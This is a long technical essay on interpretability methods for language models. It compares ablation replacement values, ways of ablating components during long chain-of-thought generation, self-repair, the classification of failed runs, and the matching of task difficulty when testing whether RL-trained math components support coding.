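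Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its correct circuit is known. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every string. Under zero ablation, this connection counts as part of the circuit, because removing the information breaks the model. It doesn't count under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. An earlier study judged three circuit-finding algorithms by the zero-ablation answer, and all three seemed to make mistakes. The algorithms themselves relied on resampling, and they made no mistakes when judged by the resampling answer.

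As with the constant 5 in the coding example, whether the connection "matters" depends on what the experimenter wants to explain. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 determines that an IOI sentence should end in a name, and mean ablation to study how it then selects the right name. The second question is usually the relevant one for the ablation test, because a model clearly needs some components to identify that it should write a program.

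Their results on the IOI circuit show that the scores can change a lot. The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported that it preserved 87% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name when they replaced everything outside it with means. Resampling gave lower scores, and other reasonable variations gave scores above 100%.

In other studies, the choice made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. Zero ablation lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6% and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%, with a spread of about 6 between samples of problems. Both lowered performance on general tasks by 1.0%. Five heads are a small part of the network, which may be why zeroing them did not cause wider damage. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation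 and reached the same conclusions about specificity.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) compared three replacements in GPT-2 small on a test of factual recall. The first MLP block ranked highest whether the experimenters zeroed each group of components, replaced its activity with the mean, or swapped in its activity from another input. This is only mildly reassuring, since methods that agree on the most important component can still rank the others differently.

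Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when a component's average activity is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) is consistent with this. The performance drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activity is often well away from zero. However, the study used a single mean, taken over all units in all layers. Positive and negative units cancel out in this mean, so it can be close to zero even if many units have large averages. The high correlations therefore don't show that using each unit's own mean would give the same results as using zero.

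Park and colleagues found that mean ablation could be less informative than zero ablation. When they replaced the outputs of a set of reasoning heads with their means, performance fell from about 60 to about 50. It fell by about the same amount when they did this to a set of heads from the base model. The reasoning heads may contribute mostly through their average output, which mean ablation preserves. Alternatively, the two sets may be about equally important, and zero ablation may separate them only because their averages differ. Park and colleagues treat a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads' entire output.

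### The same neurons under three methods

Han and colleagues made the most relevant comparison as a check on their study of 46 tasks. They ablated each task's neurons in one of their models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using counterfactual, mean and zero replacements. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain and on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual: same / other domains | Mean: same / other domains | Zero: same / other domains |
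|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern is the same under all three methods. For formal reasoning, which includes mathematics, logic and code, the drop within the domain was 12 times the drop outside it under counterfactual ablation, 13 times under mean ablation and 9 times under zero ablation. This is good evidence that the sharing Han and colleagues found is not an artefact of their main method.

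The sizes of the drops, though, are not comparable. Counterfactual ablation did four to five times as much damage to formal reasoning as the other two. Han and colleagues expected this because counterfactual ablation pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. Their method of selecting neurons probably contributed too. It estimates how much a neuron's value on the partner input would change the answer, so it favours neurons that transmit such misleading signals well.

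The 8-point drop is a better guide than the 33-point drop to how much the model needs these neurons, and it suggests that they contribute modestly to formal reasoning. The larger drop doesn't prove that formal reasoning depends on them, since in the worked example the counterfactual value reduced accuracy to 0% even though the model could answer every problem without the component.

Han and colleagues chose the right reference inputs for the counterfactual ablation. When they ablated arithmetic neurons on a coding task, they took the replacement values from the coding problem's counterfactual partner, so the replacement introduced no arithmetic into the coding task.

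### An effect that appears under only one method

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined a case in which the method seemed to decide the conclusion. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, were tested on a copying task. Each was given a run of unrelated words, followed by the start of the same run, and had to supply the word that came next the first time. The researchers extracted separate circuits for rare words, common words and two groups in between, and found that some connections appeared in only one group's circuit.

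Makou and colleagues tested whether these connections were specialised by adding each group's own connections to a core that all the circuits shared. They then measured how much accuracy improved on that group and on the others. When they replaced activity outside the circuit with resampled values, accuracy improved by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on the connections' own group, a small but statistically significant advantage in all five models. The advantage was at most 1.2 points under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation. They conclude that resampling produced the advantage.

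The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Under zero ablation, the three largest models got fewer than 1 in 200 problems right because the researchers had zeroed most of each model's connections, and a model that no longer works can't show an advantage. The 160-million-parameter model provides better evidence, because it kept some of its accuracy and the advantage still disappeared completely.

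In the three largest models, the estimated advantage was larger under mean ablation (4.8 to 6.9 points) than under resampling (1.6 to 2.8 points). The mean-ablation advantage was not significant because the results varied more, but this does not mean it had disappeared. When the researchers repeated the mean ablation with an additional group of very rare words, the advantage was positive in all three repetitions for every model.

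Their broader claim doesn't depend on this point. Even under resampling, the supposedly specialised connections helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as their own. The ablation test should compare effect sizes and their uncertainty across replacement methods, rather than only count which results pass a significance test. It should also check that the model still works under each method.

Makou and colleagues also showed that mean ablation can detect separate mechanisms where they exist. They trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. In one of these models, replacing the attention heads in the last three layers with their means cut copying accuracy from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Doing the same to the MLP blocks cut recall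 from 100% to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six of the seven models that learned both rules showed this double dissociation. In the seventh, recall also relied on attention.

### Counterfactual partners are hard to write for proofs and programs

In counterfactual ablation, a well-chosen partner shares nearly all its words with the original problem, so the inserted activity fits the rest of the network and any change must be due to the detail that differs. But the method requires a partner for every problem.

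A partner prompt is easy to find for a short question. Han and colleagues changed a line of a Python function from `z=y+3` to `z=y*3`, which changed the printed output from 19 to 48. In arithmetic questions, they changed one number. They required both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one had a counterpart in the other. They kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly.

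Suitable partner problems are hard to find for proofs. Suppose the problem is to prove that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$. Changing "even" to "odd" makes the statement false, so the partner has no proof. Changing $n^2 + n$ to $n^2 + 3n$ gives another true statement, but the proof is almost the same, so swapping activity between the two would leave most of the reasoning unchanged.

Programs raise similar difficulties. If a problem asks for the largest number in a list, its partner could ask for the smallest. The two solutions may differ by a single word, so the ablation would test little more than whether the model read the request correctly. A larger change, such as allowing roads of negative length in a shortest-route problem, can call for a different algorithm, and the two solutions then stop lining up after a few lines. Each problem also has many correct programs, so the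 experimenter can't track the probability of a single right answer.

Even with short pairs, swapping in activity from the partner prompt can leave the reasoning intact. In three of the four logic tasks that Han and colleagues used, the partner prompt replaces "Which is right?" with "Which is wrong?". The premises and the deduction stay the same. A component that works out what follows from the premises may therefore produce nearly the same output for both prompts, and the swap would have almost no effect on it. The ablation would mostly affect components that turn the deduction into an answer.

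Li and Janson point out that writing partner prompts is subjective and must be redone for each task. This is a particular problem when comparing domains. If the mathematics partners change a calculation but the coding partners change only the wording of the request, ablation could harm mathematics more than coding purely because of that difference in the prompts.

The kind of partner also determines how much damage counterfactual ablation does, which explains an apparent conflict in the evidence. Counterfactual ablation was by far the most damaging method in Han and colleagues' experiment, where the partners had a specific different answer. It was among the least damaging in Li and Janson's experiment on IOI, where the partners had random new names that did not point to the wrong name in the original sentence. For the median component in that experiment, optimal ablation caused 88.9% as much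 loss as counterfactual ablation. In the worked example, a neutral partner would have $s = 0$, so the component would write 5 and the model would stay at 100%.

For open-ended problems, counterfactual ablation is best used as a supplement. The experimenter can apply it to the math gain set on short tasks with a single answer, such as predicting what a program prints, to learn what information the components carry.

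### Which method to use first

Mean ablation should be tried first, replacing the removed activity with its overall mean on the target task. This tests whether coding needs what the components contribute, because it removes that contribution without pushing the model towards the answer to another problem. The means should be calculated separately for each model, and the same method should be used for mathematics, coding, logic and the control task.

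Resampling from the same reference sets is the best check because it always inserts values that the component does produce, while a mean can be a value that it never takes. If a component writes 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean is 5, and the later layers may respond to a 5 unpredictably. Li and Janson show that the mean is guaranteed to be the best constant only under restrictive assumptions, chiefly that the later layers respond to the component linearly. Resampling results depend on which input supplies the values, so the experimenter should average over several random choices.

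Zero ablation is useful mainly for comparison with earlier studies, many of which used nothing else. For example, Chen and colleagues set the 46 heads in CircuitLens to zero, so some of the damage they found may reflect the loss of the heads' average output.

When the methods disagree, the smallest drop in performance is usually the best estimate of how much the task needs the components. If the model still codes well after a replacement that carries no information about the problem, then coding doesn't require the information that the replacement removed. The other drops still provide evidence about how the model uses the components.

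| Result on coding | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Falls under both mean and resampling | coding uses what the components contribute on each problem | compare with the controls |
| Holds under mean, falls under resampling | coding reads the components but has enough other evidence | check whether the pass rate falls slightly under the mean |
| Falls under mean, holds under resampling | the mean is an unusual value for these components | fit an optimal constant, which should remove the drop |
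| Falls only under zero | the later layers expect a steady level of activity | insert the base model's activity to see whether RL set that level |
| Falls only under counterfactual ablation | the components carry the answer, but so do others | do not count this as evidence that coding needs them |

The methods will often differ only in degree. Suppose RL added 10 points on coding, and ablating the math gain set removes 3 of those points with mean replacement and 7 with resampling. The experimenter should report both figures and treat 3 points as the better estimate of what depends on the components. To check whether even the 3 points are partly due to spoofing, the experimenter can replace the activity with an optimal constant, fitted on the reference problems and tested on new ones.

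The experimenter should choose the main replacement method before seeing any coding results. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, the headline figure for the same neurons in the same model could be 33 points or 6, depending on the method.

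## How is a component ablated while a model writes a long solution?

Most experiments that compare replacement values use tasks with very short answers, but reasoning models write far more. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. The solutions averaged 4,208 tokens. The network runs again for every token, so the experimenter has to decide during which runs to disable the math gain set, and whether the model should write its own text or follow existing text.

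### While reading, while writing, or both

When a model reads a prompt, each attention head stores a *key* and a *value* for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. The stored keys and values make up the *KV cache*. As the model writes, each new token uses the cache and adds its own key and value.

Ablating a component only while the model reads the prompt changes what later layers store about the problem, but the component still works normally while the model writes the solution. Ablating it only during writing leaves the reading intact. The last prompt token counts as part of the writing because the model's output there is the first token of the solution.

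In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) measured how much reading the prompt and writing the answer each matter for behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models on 12 narrow tasks, then had each base model write answers using the fine-tuned model's cache. With the cache for the prompt alone, the base models mostly took on habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, but generally not skills such as turning text into a structured record. Those skills depended on using the fine-tuned weights while writing the answer.

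One of the habits, reasoning step by step even when told to give only the final number, also passed through the cache. Prompt-only ablation could therefore help test whether RL mainly makes the model write more. If disabling the math gain set during the prompt is enough to remove the coding gain, the set may be switching on a way of answering, such as the thinking mode that Zhu and colleagues studied. If the gain disappears only when the set is disabled while the model writes, the set is more likely to be involved in working out the solution itself.

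This evidence is indirect, because the models learned by imitation and none had mathematical RL. A model also has to understand the problem as it reads, so a drop under prompt-only ablation could mean that it misread the question. The experimenter can test for this by ablating only at the tokens before the question, such as the standard system message, which cannot contain any information about the problem. In one of the models, Loos and Eberle found that these tokens accounted for much of the effect for several habits.

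One can also ablate a component only at selected tokens. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions that go wrong because of a single plus or minus sign. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 instead of 83 as the determinant of a matrix because it wrote one minus where a plus belonged. They intervened only at the point where the model was about to write the sign, so any effect had to come from that decision. Ablating at selected tokens is more precise but hard to use across domains, because a sign in a determinant has no obvious counterpart in a program that sorts names. For the main test, it's better to ablate at every token of the prompt and the solution.

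### Free writing or a fixed solution

In *free writing*, the ablated model writes its own solution and a program grades it. The pass rate is based on these grades, and this is the only way to test whether the model can still solve the problem.

The alternative is to score a fixed solution, which researchers call *teacher forcing*. The intact model writes a solution $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The ablated model then reads this text, and at each token the experimenter records the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The damage is the average rise in loss:

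$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) - \ln p^{-S}(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the intact model's probability, $p^{-S}$ is the probability with the set $S$ ablated, and $w_{<t}$ is the prompt and the solution's earlier tokens. Scoring a fixed solution takes much less computation than generating a new one, and it shows where in the text the damage occurs.

But the average loss can hide serious damage. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token solution decide the answer, and ablation lowers the log-probability of each by 1. The average loss rises by only 0.01. It also reflects harmless changes, such as a higher probability of "so" where the solution has "therefore". And the model's errors can't affect later steps. If the ablated model would have written 54 after "7 × 8 =", it is still given 56 and continues from there.

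Agarwal and colleagues made all their main measurements on fixed solutions. When they let the model write freely, strong interventions often left no final answer that a program could read, so they couldn't score the output at scale. Loos and Eberle also used fixed text for part of their study, and warn that the scores may not match how a model behaves when it writes freely. Fixed solutions are therefore best for searching for components and locating damage, but the conclusion about coding and logic should rest on free writing.

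### Small errors compound

Letting the model write freely introduces its own bias, because a longer solution gives an ablation more chances to do harm. Suppose ablation causes an unrecoverable error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token. A solution of $n$ tokens then avoids such errors with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

| Chance of a fatal slip per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
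|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 2% |

If mathematics solutions have 4,000 tokens and programs have 300, a slip rate of 0.1% per token ruins 98% of the mathematics solutions and 26% of the programs. The ablated components would then seem to matter much more for mathematics, even though the damage per token is the same.

The best protection is to choose tasks with solutions of similar length. The experimenter can also estimate the slip rate from the accuracy before and after ablation, $A$ and $A^{-S}$:

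$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{A}{A^{-S}}$$

If ablation lowers mathematics accuracy from 70% to 35% with 4,000-token solutions, the damage rate is about 0.017% per token. If it lowers coding accuracy from 60% to 54% with 600-token solutions, the rate is about 0.018% per token. The damage per token is therefore almost the same, even though accuracy drops by 35 points in mathematics and 6 points in coding.

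This estimate is rough because reasoning models recover from some errors. Bogdan and colleagues describe a solution in which the model first concluded that a number has 20 binary digits, then calculated 19 by another route, identified the conflict and corrected its answer. If a model makes a slip at 0.1% of tokens but corrects 90% of them, about 67% of its 4,000-token solutions contain no uncorrected slip. If an ablation reduces the share it corrects to 50%, that figure falls to about 14%, even with the same rate of slips. Ablating a component that helps with checking may therefore have a large effect on long solutions and very little on short ones. Correcting for length would wrongly remove part of that effect.

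The experimenter can also ablate the set for the same number of tokens in every task. For instance, they could disable it for 300 tokens from a random point in the solution, then restore it and let the model finish. However, a model with more left to write has more opportunity to correct the resulting errors.

### What to insert when positions do not line up

Token positions don't correspond across long solutions, so mean ablation has to use a mean taken across positions. The experimenter should compute one mean over all the solution tokens and another over the prompt tokens, where a component may behave differently. Fixed markers in the prompt can still each have their own mean, because they have the same role in every problem.

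Replacing the component's output with its mean for each type of token, such as digits, operators and ordinary words, removes less information than using the overall mean. It keeps the component's usual response to a digit and removes only what distinguishes one digit from another in context. If the model can still code under this ablation but not under ablation with the overall mean, coding may need the component only to register what kind of token comes next.

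Resampling is harder. If the experimenter draws a new random value at every token, a component that normally stays steady through a whole sentence will fluctuate, which could do damage unrelated to lost information. It's better to start at a random point in one other solution and copy an unbroken stretch of values for all the ablated components at once. When that stretch ends, the experimenter can continue with another.

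Researchers can also match replacement values by a token's role instead of its position. In some tests, Agarwal and colleagues replaced a layer's activity at the sign with its average at the same kind of sign in other solutions. Inserting the average from correct solutions repaired almost none of the errors, but inserting the average from wrong solutions into correct ones changed the sign in 79 of 107 cases in one model. Matching by role works only where someone has marked the corresponding tokens.

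### Ablation that preserves attention patterns

Ablating an early component changes the input to later attention heads, so they may attend to different tokens. A drop in performance can therefore come from losing the information the component supplied or from the change in where later heads attend.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe a way to keep attention patterns fixed during ablation. They run the intact model on a text and record every head's attention weights, then ablate a head and rerun the model on the same text with all heads using the recorded weights. The ablation still changes the information that later heads copy, but not where they copy it from. Full ablation gave similar results in their experiments, but they used small models and measured how well the models predicted human reading times.

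The two methods' results could differ much more in a reasoning model. The inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues studied work by changing where other heads attend, so ablation with fixed patterns would largely miss their contribution. Full ablation is therefore the better main test. If coding performance drops under full ablation but not with fixed patterns, the math gain set probably matters for coding because it influences where other heads attend.

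Attention patterns recorded from the intact model are easy to apply when the solution is already written. When the ablated model writes its own solution, it soon produces text that the intact model never wrote, so no recorded attention weights exist for it. The experimenter would have to run the intact model alongside, on the text the ablated model has written so far, and copy its attention weights at each token. This roughly doubles the computation.

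### Head ablations in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues ran one of the few ablation experiments on long chains of thought. They studied *receiver heads*, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, often ones that set out a plan or express doubt about an earlier step. They ranked all 1,920 heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by this tendency and ablated the top 128, 256 or 512. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 mathematics problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer.

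| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 128 | no significant change | no significant change |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 512 receiver heads caused a drop 9.6 points larger than ablating 512 control heads, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). This is reasonable evidence that receiver heads matter more than other heads. But ablating the control heads still caused a drop of 26.8 points, about three quarters of the drop from ablating receiver heads. The 9.6-point figure may understate the difference, because some late layers had too few other heads left and the two sets overlapped there.

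Bogdan and colleagues counted unfinished answers as wrong in these figures. When they excluded them, accuracy was 29% without the receiver heads and 39% without the control heads. This small change suggests that only about one answer in twenty was unfinished in either condition, so endless output does not explain the result.

The model could lose 128 heads with no clear effect. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long solutions give a model many chances to correct errors and compensate for the loss. If these solutions were about as long as the ones they measured elsewhere, even losing 512 receiver heads would mean only one error that makes the final answer wrong in about 5,000 tokens.

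But the choice of heads probably matters too. Bogdan and colleagues selected heads by the shape of their attention. In CircuitLens, Chen and colleagues selected 46 heads by their effect on hard problems, and ablating them was enough to ruin a smaller model. The paper doesn't state what value replaced the heads' output. If it was zero, some of the damage may come from losing the heads' average activity.

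### Why ablation can miss a component that matters

A component can contribute to an answer even though removing it changes little, because other components make up for the loss. This compensation is called *self-repair* or the Hydra effect.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates the problem with a toy model. A component normally passes on its input $u$, so its output is $x = u$. A later part adds $f$, making the final output $y = x + f$. Suppose $f$ is 0 when $x = u$, and $u$ otherwise. If ablation sets $x$ to zero, the later part supplies $u$ and the final output is still $y = u$. Suppose instead that $f = -x$. The later part then always cancels the component, so $y$ is zero with or without ablation. Ablation has no effect in either case, but the component was supplying the answer only in the first.

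In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2 small, where three heads do much of the copying of the correct name in the IOI task. The intact model's logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowers this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

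Do backups switch on after the damage, or were they already at work? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal for the answer. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

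$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is called a *counterweight* because it opposes the main signal in the intact model. For example, if $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, it contributes −2 when the signal is intact and +1 when the signal is neutral. Its contribution rises because there is no longer a signal to oppose, although the rise can look like compensation for the missing signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

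Ahmad and colleagues contrast this with *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. Their own result explains the components they tested well, but they chose components whose outputs had an obvious connection to truth or falsehood, and the answers were a single token. The result adds a reason to compare replacement values, since zero, mean and resample ablation leave the signal at different strengths and so cause different amounts of compensation.

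Compensation also occurs in the middle of mathematical solutions. Agarwal and colleagues found that removing the sign information from any one late layer usually had almost no effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing it from five layers at once reduced the model's preference for the wrong sign by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on calculus problems. Both drops were larger than those from any of 40 random sets of five layers. Phi-4 was far more resistant, since ablating its 15 most important layers lowered the preference by only 1.34 logits, compared with a typical margin of 17.8.

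Coding performance may survive ablation of the math gain set because other components compensate (self-repair). In that case, coding doesn't need the set, but the intact model may still use it. Whether the model uses it is more important for explaining why mathematical RL improved coding.

### Does RL make the network more redundant?

Self-repair would be a bigger problem if RL increased it, because the test compares ablations in the RL model and the base model. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after further training. They scored every connection on the opening part of each model's own solutions, using edge attribution patching, a faster method related to EAP-IG. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that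 both models in a pair solved with answers of similar length.

In the three pairs trained with online RL, where the model learns from solutions it has just written, the connections usually had higher average scores after RL, and importance was spread more evenly. On MATH problems, with the longest excerpts, the average score rose by about 7% in DeepSeekMath and 13% in Mistral. The fourth pair, trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers, showed no consistent rise.

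Zhang and colleagues conclude that online RL makes information flow more redundant and flexible. That is plausible, but they inferred it from attribution scores and did not ablate anything, and two pathways can both be active even if neither can replace the other. One of the three RL models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, was also trained on code.

If they are right, the gain score from the search for components will be too low. Suppose ablation lowers the base model from 50% to 40%, but lowers the RL model only from 70% to 65% because it has more backups. The gain score is then 5 − 10 = −5, even if the ablated components contributed to the improvement. One could test whether RL added redundancy by ablating several components separately and together in both models. If it did, the damage from ablating them together should exceed the sum of the separate damages by a wider margin in the RL model than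 in the base model.

### Working around self-repair

The simplest remedy is to ablate the components of the math gain set together, including likely backups. Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring a candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main set $S$ removed:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ intact}$$

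A backup has little effect while $S$ is intact and a much larger effect once $S$ is ablated. On the IOI task, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. To use this in the ablation test, the experimenter should search for backups on mathematics problems only and enlarge the random control set to match.

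Self-repair is another reason to vary the number of components ablated. If Bogdan and colleagues had stopped at 128 heads, they would have found no sign that receiver heads matter. A sweep shows whether performance falls gradually or holds until the backup components are ablated too.

A third option is to measure a component's *direct effect* by removing it while holding later components at the values they have in the intact model, so that they cannot compensate. This requires a fixed text. Freezing every later component also blocks the normal route by which a middle layer influences the answer, so it's better to freeze only the backups, the components that would compensate. When Gong and colleagues did this after removing the main heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply. Direct logit attribution, which reads a component's contribution straight from its output, is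 quicker, but Ahmad and colleagues note that it becomes less reliable further from the final layer.

### Scoring runs that fail

An ablated model can fail without reasoning badly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a damaged copy of a model lost track of the numbers in the problem, then broke off or repeated itself until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The undamaged model also sometimes reached a result and then repeated one sentence until the limit. A grader that records only that an answer is missing would not distinguish these two failures.

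The experimenter should therefore sort every run before calculating the pass rate.

| Outcome | How to identify it | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong format | only the lenient grader accepts it | answer format |
| Wrong answer | the run finishes, and both graders reject the answer | reasoning, or understanding of the problem |
| Loop | the end of the text repeats | stopping, or general ability to write |
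| Cut off | the run reaches the limit without looping | longer or less decisive solutions |
| Broken off | the run stops early with no answer | general ability to write |

Loos and Eberle detect loops with explicit rules. One rule flags a text that ends with the same string of up to 40 characters at least five times in a row, and another flags a text if at most a quarter of its last 30 words are distinct. In one of their tasks, 17% to 41% of the answers looped after a swap, and Loos and Eberle report these answers separately. Correct programs can also end repetitively, for example with a row of closing brackets, so the rules need checking against the intact model's correct programs.

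*APR* (2026) reports that 23.2% of the truncated responses in its analysis had already reached the correct answer in their reasoning. To recover these answers, the experimenter can stop the run and add a line such as "Therefore, the final answer is", as Bogdan and colleagues did in another experiment. This works for mathematics and logic, but an unfinished program usually has no short answer to extract.

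It's best to report accuracy both with unfinished runs counted as wrong and with those runs left out. Leaving them out can overstate the ablated model's accuracy, because the runs that finish are often on easier problems. The intact and ablated models should have the same token limit, well above the usual length of a solution. If raising the limit restores much of the lost accuracy, the ablation mainly made the solutions longer.

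## Which coding, logic and control tasks are of matched difficulty?

Suppose that ablating the math gain set lowers the pass rate from 50% to 27% on coding problems and from 98% to 95% on simple factual questions. The same amount of damage could have caused both drops, because the coding problems were much harder to begin with. The larger drop on coding therefore doesn't show that the ablation is selective.

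### Equal damage can look unequal

Many educational tests rely on a simple model in which the log-odds of solving a problem are the solver's ability $\theta$ minus the problem's difficulty $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

If ablation lowers ability by $\delta$, the log-odds fall by $\delta$ on every problem, and the pass rate $p$ becomes:

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{\delta}}$$

Ablation could also do a different kind of damage, such as making the model leave half of its answers unfinished regardless of the problem's difficulty.

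| Pass rate before ablation | After losing one unit of log-odds | After half of all answers break off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 27% | 25% |
| 90% | 77% | 45% |
| 98% | 95% | 49% |

An ablation that lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by one unit reduces pass rates most on tasks of medium difficulty, while one that makes half of the model's answers break off reduces them most on the easiest tasks. The experimenter usually doesn't know which kind of damage the ablation did, so no formula can reliably correct for a difference in difficulty. Matching tasks by their starting pass rate avoids the problem, because their pass rates should then drop equally under either kind of damage.

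Tasks of matched difficulty need similar distributions of per-problem pass rates, as well as equal averages. Suppose the model solves every coding problem 50% of the time, but solves half of the control problems 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Both tasks average 50%. If an ablation lowers the log-odds of solving each problem by one, the coding average falls to 27% but the control average falls only to 48%.

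The 46-task study by Han and colleagues is less exposed to this problem than most, partly because average accuracy ranged only from 81% in physical reasoning to 85% in language. More importantly, they compared the effects of different ablations on the same tasks, as Li and Subramani did with the specificity gap. Matching difficulty matters most when an experimenter compares different tasks under the same ablation, such as coding and a control task.

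### Chapman and Chapman on matched tasks

Psychologists met this problem decades ago in schizophrenia research. Patients tend to do worse than other people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), Chapman and Chapman recall that many findings in the field contradicted each other, and that they came to suspect their own results as well as other people's.

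Chapman and Chapman concluded that researchers can easily mistake a general deficit for a specific one, and that a surprisingly large number of published findings were artefacts of this kind. People with a general deficit fall furthest behind on the tasks whose scores are most reliable and vary most, which tend to have problems of medium difficulty. A test is reliable if differences in its scores reflect real differences between people rather than chance.

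Chapman and Chapman, in *Psychological Bulletin*, recommend matching tasks on reliability, the shape of the score distribution, and the mean, variance and shape of the item difficulty distribution. They would match tasks using only the healthy group, whose counterpart in an ablation experiment is the intact RL model. Matching on the ablated model's scores would remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

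A drop in coding performance after ablation needs to be compared with performance on other tasks, even though testing coding alone would avoid the need to match difficulty. Strauss (2001) makes a similar point about patients in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*. Their deficits often do not occur in isolation, so showing that one is specific requires control tasks that measure other abilities.

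### Resource artefacts

A related concept in neuropsychology is the *resource artefact*, Tim Shallice's term for a pattern that arises when damage reduces the resources of a single system and performance falls sooner on the more demanding task. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) discusses Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are more demanding, so nobody would conclude from this that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

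A double dissociation does not always rule this out. Suppose an experimenter ablates a small set of heads chosen for coding and a large set chosen for factual recall, with these results:

| Ablated set | Coding | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Small set, chosen for coding | 60% | 88% |
| Large set, chosen for recall | 30% | 10% |

Each set seems to harm its own task more than the other. But the recall set, which is larger, did more damage to both tasks than the coding set did. The results would look the same if both tasks used the same components and recall withstood mild damage well but collapsed under severe damage. Shallice's stricter requirement is a crossover, in which each set harms its own task more than the other set does. The example fails this test because the recall set harmed coding more than the coding set did.

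Even a crossover does not show that each module is dedicated to one task. Davies describes two modules that both tasks use, with one task depending more on the first module and the other more on the second. Partial damage to each module could then produce a crossover.

### Objections to matching

The example above also shows the main weakness of matching. Coding and recall both started at 90%, but they might decline at different rates as damage increased. A partial remedy is to ablate random sets of components of increasing size and check that the matched tasks decline at similar rates.

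Matching can also distort the tasks. If a model solves 90% of the coding problems and 30% of the logic puzzles, matched sets will consist of its hardest coding problems and its easiest puzzles, which may hardly need logic. It's better to use tasks whose difficulty the experimenter can adjust than to select heavily from tasks of fixed difficulty.

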